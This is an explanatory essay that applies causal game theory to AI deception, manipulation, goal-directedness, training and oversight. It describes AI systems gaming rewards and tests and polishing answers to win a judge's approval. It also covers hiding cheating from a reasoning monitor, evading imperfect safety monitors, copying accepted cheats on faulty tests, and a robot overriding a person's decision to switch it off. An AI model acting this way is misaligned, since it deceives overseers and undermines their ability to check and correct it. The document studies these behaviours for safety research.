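The definition of belief is based on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. We can therefore attribute beliefs to a program without looking inside it, but these don't always match what we ordinarily mean by belief. For example, a homeowner who buys fire insurance would count as believing that her house will burn down, because she acts as she would if she knew there was going to be a fire, and she wouldn't buy the insurance if she knew there wasn't.

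Sahbane and colleagues' main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees which and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

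In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. When a weak signaller defends, the target doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't attack a signaller it knew to be strong, so the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. The weak signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, so it meets all three conditions.

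This is a borderline case of deception, because the target knows the signaller's policy. It knows that weak signallers defend too, so it still assigns probability 0.9 to the signaller being strong, as it would with no signal. Sparing the signaller is therefore a good choice on average, although it is wrong one time in ten. The case meets the definition of deception because the target would have learned the truth if the signaller had followed an honest policy. One could also say that the signaller merely conceals its weakness.

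If the signaller were honest, its expected payoff would fall only from 2.9 to 2.8, while the target's would rise from 0.9 to 1. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of training a signaller to be honest. The first, path-specific objectives, trains the signaller as if its action had no influence on the target. The signaller then has no reason to defend when weak, and it learns to be honest.

The first method fails in the second game, where the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to a target, who bets on which number the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains when the target is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. Its payoff depends entirely on its influence over the target, so without that influence it has nothing to learn from.

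The second method, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts a better one only if a check finds no deception in any possible situation. It found the best honest policy in both games, while training without either method produced deception in both. Both games had one step and a fixed target, and were small enough to check every case. Sahbane and colleagues warn that this may be impractical in larger games.

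### Manipulation

"Manipulation" has a narrow meaning in Pfeffer and Gal's reasoning patterns, where a shop owner who openly sets a salesman's commission manipulates him. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) is closer to everyday usage and describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For incentives, it uses the instrumental control incentive, which an AI system has over people if it can gain by influencing them.

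Incentives and intent don't distinguish manipulation from good service. Suppose the video recommender knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, and can show her either of these or something addictive. She watches anything that suits her taste and anything addictive. The recommender does equally well by matching her taste or by always showing addictive videos, and under both policies it intends her to watch. We can tell the policies apart by intervening to replace her with a user who watches only what suits her taste. The matching policy still works on this user, and the addictive one never does. But we first have to decide that giving in to addictive videos is a weakness and liking comedy isn't, and we can't get that judgment from the causal model.

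Covertness seems to offer only a partial way round this. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, regard it as a useful sign of manipulation that sometimes misleads. Manipulators often hide what they are doing, but the paper points out that people also manipulate each other openly, for example with guilt trips.

Covertness is also hard to express in a causal graph. A missing arrow can show that the target doesn't observe an action, but the recommender's user sees every video it shows her and may not know the policy behind them. We could call an influence covert if the target would behave differently once she knew the policy. But in a Nash equilibrium, every agent already responds to the others' actual policies. The target in the war game knows that weak signallers defend and still doesn't attack, so by this test the signaller's deception isn't covert. To model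 someone who is mistaken about a policy, we need something like the subjective games of Foxabbott and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act restricts techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative, which raises the question of whose purpose counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possibilities, including the intentions of the designer, the product or the user. Another option is to consider only which effects of the system were foreseeable, as in negligence law. That would replace the test of intention with something closer to the degree of blame. A company could then be responsible if its app predictably made people lose years to scrolling, even if nobody intended it.

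### Does the modeller supply the goals?

All these definitions assume that an agent has goals, and most also assume that it has beliefs. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we can't measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal, because such a measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system. They discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates behaviour as more goal-directed the better it can be predicted by assuming that the system is pursuing a given goal.

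Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve a mouse that runs towards some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three. If every path leads into a black hole, the mouse will reach it whether it wanders at random or heads straight there, so its behaviour can't show whether it wants to. With two mice, the modeller also has to assume whether they are cooperating or competing, and each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that game theory can handle this, but object that the calculations soon become impractical and that the assumptions limit which intentions the modeller can find.

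One reply is that agents with different goals can be expected to behave differently when someone intervenes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a version of its definition that can be applied without knowing the agent's payoffs, by fixing an outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. It applies this to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, and another on levels with the coin in various places. Both ran to the far right when the coin was there. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the first program, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. The second program no longer ran to the end. An observer who said that both programs were trying to get the coin would be wrong about the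 first, whichever model she preferred.

Feeding the mouse first or swapping the cheese, for example, can separate its goals in a similar way. This answers part of the objection, but the modeller still has to choose the variables, as in the trolley case, and no one can try every intervention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that its behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own goals and beliefs, but only for an agent that acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains.

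The test can give absurd results when real systems don't meet its assumptions. The same paper tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user, which is plausible.

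In another conversation, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence made the danger of the request more obvious. The sentence was supposed to fix one outcome and change nothing else, but it also gave the model new information.

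## Causal games as models of AI training and oversight

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries many actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and training adjusts the system to do more of what brought the most reward. A causal game can represent this by treating the reward as the system's payoff and its trained behaviour as its decision rule. A designer who changes the reward before training makes a pre-policy intervention, because training adapts the decision rule to the new reward. A change to a single episode after training is a post-policy intervention.

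### Impressing the judge

Many developers base an AI system's reward on human judgement, which the system may be able to influence. Suppose a system answers questions and receives a reward of 1 if an overseer approves the answer and 0 otherwise. It can write plainly or in a polished style that sounds expert but makes errors more likely.

| Style | Answer is right | Overseer approves if right | Overseer approves if wrong | Average reward |
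|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 90% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Polished | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0.81 |

Training favours the polished style, although it makes the answers worse. The graph has two routes from style to reward:

style → correctness → verdict → reward

style → impression → verdict → reward

Because of the second route, the system can have an instrumental control incentive over the overseer's impression, and with these numbers it does. If a polished answer made the same impression as a plain one, its average reward would fall from 0.81 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

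Now let the overseer respond. Before reading an answer, she can decide to look up the correct one, which costs her 0.2 and guarantees a right verdict. She gets 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The relevance test gives these arrows for the mechanised graph:

| Mechanism | Matters to the system's rule | Matters to the overseer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| How style affects correctness | yes | yes |
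| How style affects the impression | yes | yes |
| How the overseer reaches a verdict | yes | yes |
| Reward function | yes | no |
| Overseer's payoff function | no | yes |
| System's rule | – | yes |
| Overseer's checking rule | yes | – |

The best choice for each rule depends on the other. Without checking, the overseer correctly judges 87% of plain answers and 73% of polished ones, so checking is worthwhile only if the system often writes polished answers. In the only equilibrium, the system uses each style half the time and the overseer checks 6/11 of the answers.

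Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.5 whenever a check exposes a wrong answer. If the overseer kept checking at the old rate, the system would always write plainly, but then she would have no reason to check. In the new equilibrium, she checks only 4/9 of the answers, and the system still writes half of all answers in the polished style. The penalty reduces the overseer's work but doesn't improve the answers.

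Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training that combines a reward for completing a task with a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Suppose that breaking a rule raises the chance of completing a task worth 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and that the penalty is 2. Breaking the rule then increases the expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. Baum points out that further training can make the system less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

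### Finding the agents by experiment

In these examples the modeller decided in advance which variables were decisions and which were payoffs. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show how to identify decisions and payoffs by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

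In one example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse chooses right. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew it, it would choose left.

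The experimenter starts with three ordinary variables (choice, position and cheese obtained) and a mechanism variable for each, without knowing which variable is the decision.

1. Take two variables and hold all the others fixed. Change the first, and draw an arrow to the second if it responds. Repeat for every pair in both directions, which here makes 30 tests, each under many settings of the other variables.
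2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response survives when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects anything further on. Then check whether the response stops when the second mechanism's variable no longer affects anything. If both are true, call the arrow terminal.
3. Mark a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and as a utility if one runs out of its mechanism.
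4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms.

The mouse's rule responds to where the cheese usually is. Getting the cheese affects nothing later in this model, so the first check changes nothing. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, it would have no reason to respond, so the arrow is terminal and the cheese is a utility. The rule also responds to how slippery the ice is, but only while position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so position is just a means to that end.

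Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct game under five assumptions. Agents play best responses in every situation, and they break ties between equally good rules by a fixed order of preference. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, so a company that sets prices in two unrelated markets would appear as two agents. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond for the sake of later consequences. Finally, the experimenter can set every mechanism to any deterministic function, and the agents learn of the change.

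The rule about ties excludes games like the one between the system and the overseer, because in equilibrium both are indifferent between their actions but must randomise at particular rates. Setting every mechanism at will is also far easier in a simulation than in a company with human overseers.

Under this method, a process can count as an agent even if the system it produces does not. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes. Current language models complicate this distinction because they can read about a change and act on it without retraining.

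### Learning a goal by watching

The system in the feedback example gains from a favourable verdict even when the verdict is wrong. An assistance game changes the payoff rather than the judge. A person and a robot share one payoff, which depends on the person's goal. The person knows the goal, but the robot has to infer it from her behaviour. Her behaviour is evidence about the robot's payoff but doesn't determine it, so the robot gains nothing by producing misleading evidence.

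Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this kind of game in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In one of their examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

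If the person ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips whenever θ was above 1/2. But if θ were 0.52, the robot would see two paperclips, infer an average θ of 3/4, and make 90 more, for a total payoff of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each and the robot takes this to mean "roughly indifferent", it makes 50 more of each, for a total payoff of 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, because this teaches the robot more, even though it makes her own output slightly less valuable.

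The arrows between the person's rule and the robot's rule run both ways, because the best way to teach depends on how the robot learns. This raises the problem of equilibrium selection again. In another equilibrium, the person makes two staples when she mainly wants paperclips, and the robot reads the signal in reverse. If the robot had learned one code and the person used the other, the robot would make 90 of the wrong item.

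A robot in an assistance game can also have a reason to let a person switch it off. Suppose its plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching it off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, while letting her decide is worth 6 if she never errs. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should defer as long as e is below 0.4. But if it is 99% sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it should defer only if she errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is confident but wrong about her goal would therefore override her even when she is right to stop it.

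### Training a system to ignore a route to reward

A developer may not be able to write down the person's goal or a sensible prior over it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the reward function unchanged and remove one of the routes by which the system can earn reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as with someone's political beliefs. A developer may not be able to say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, or may think it wrong to encourage any.

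The training calculates each action's reward as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under a default action. In the feedback example, the delicate variable is the overseer's impression and the default is plain writing. The reward still depends on whether the answer is right, but polish can no longer raise it by improving the overseer's impression. A polished answer then gets a reward of 0.62 and a plain one still gets 0.69, so the system learns to write plainly.

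This removes the system's incentive to influence the overseer's impression, but the system can still influence it. Suppose a third style is right 75% of the time and happens to sound as expert as the polished one. Its training reward is 0.725, so the system adopts it. The overseer then approves 60% of its errors, and 15% of all answers are wrong but approved, compared with 6% for plain writing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They describe proving stability as an open challenge and say earlier methods relied on stability without acknowledging it.

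The developer also has to know what the delicate variable would have been under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify this for effects that take more than one time step, so the developer needs a causal model or a simulation. For a chatbot in a long conversation, the developer would have to estimate how the user's beliefs would have developed if the chatbot had said something else at the start.

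Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) needs no such estimate. Sebastian Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind published the method in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows, so a system can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easy to get. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's rating of how useful the step is likely to be later.

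Suppose a system writes tests for a program, then writes the program itself, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes. Its programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training gives the test-writing step an average reward of 0.6 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so the system learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for that step is only the overseer's rating, perhaps 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. In the causal graph, the two steps become separate agents with separate payoffs, and no path runs from the tests through the program to the test-writing agent's payoff.

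The researchers tried MONA in three settings. In the first, a task like this one, a language model wrote both tests and code. In the second, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries, with a reward biased by applicants' nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on information about nationality in a summary that was supposed to leave it out. In the third, a simulated robot was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented the multi-step hack in all three settings without the overseer having to recognise it.

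MONA's main drawback is that it may produce a less capable system than ordinary training would. If an early step is useful for reasons the overseer can't foresee, the overseer gives it a low rating and training discourages it. MONA also requires someone to rate the steps. If the overseer waits to see how a step turned out before rating it, this restores the causal path from later results to the first step's payoff. MONA doesn't help with hacks that take only one step, such as the polished answer.

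### An accidental penalty and a shared record

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives overseers a chance to notice cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and separate from any released model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

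If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of cheats, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned cheats rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. This fall is much smaller than 61%, but the measures needn't agree, because the 61% comes from counting words and the signs of cheating are indirect.

The accident was a pre-policy intervention on the reward function. The model's decision rule could adapt to it through training, but the people responsible didn't adapt because they hadn't intended the penalty. In a comparable run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about cheating.

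A causal game would have predicted the direction of this result. A system can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The second is the best response if cheating increases the system's reward and staying silent doesn't reduce it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same kind of concealment in 2025. The game wouldn't have predicted 36.4%, since a best responder would have concealed every cheat. The prediction also assumes that the model can cheat just as well without writing about it. The same penalty might reduce cheating that is so complicated that the model has to plan it in writing.

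Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied models whose training had already ended. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. They could submit honest code that failed, report the test, or cheat. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

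A teammate's cheat gives an agent both a working method and a sign that cheating succeeds. To separate these, Vaid showed agents the same code and changed only the label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents with an empty record cheated after reading a sentence that said code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and didn't get that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

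These are post-policy interventions on what agents observe. The models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed, so no training process could respond, but an agent's action could still depend on what it read. One can also treat the agent as choosing its policy after seeing the label, which it uses as information about how its work will be judged. The causal game then predicts that agents will cheat more when the record shows that cheats are accepted, if their utility functions give more weight to passing code than to following the rule.

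The rest of the results fit that model less well. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that the record almost always labelled as rejected. An agent choosing its best response to win approval would have had little reason to cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating, even though they repeated a rule that the agents already had. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% cheated, compared with 82% if the record labelled the cheat as accepted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A modeller could fit all this by giving each AI model its own payoffs and a tendency to imitate, but would have to infer both from the results, so the game mostly describes Vaid's experiments as a whole rather than predicting their outcomes.

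Seeing an accepted cheat also affected how agents behaved on the next problem. When agents that had seen one got a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Since the weights never changed, the conversation itself probably carried most of the effect.

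### Are trained systems best responders?

Some models reason explicitly about how to earn reward. In transcripts from OpenAI, a model deciding whether to falsify a log speculates about how the scoring works, including whether it looks for particular keywords. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* discusses an increase in such reasoning during part of the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, before any safety training. This suggests that reinforcement learning for capabilities can push a model towards treating the reward as its payoff, but it doesn't show that the model finds the best response or would pursue reward in the same way after training.

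Some evidence also suggests that reward affects a model's behavior less than a causal game would imply. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* finds that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text and example answers, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. For those properties, the arrow from the reward function to the model's rule may be weak or missing. The model would then resemble the firm that hires out of habit, and a designer who changed only the reward might see little effect.

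Models also differ widely on the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Different training rewards could produce such a gap even if both models were best responders in training, but an analyst who knew only the test scenarios and their scoring could not have predicted either rate.

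Best response is therefore a reasonable first assumption for predicting which way a reward will push a system during long training, but it is a poor guide to how often the finished system will cheat. Baum's analysis also suggests caution, because a system that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only in safety training. To test whether a behaviour responds to the reward, a developer can train two small copies that differ only in the reward function and compare them on ordinary tasks. Google made a similar comparison by accident with its two runs.
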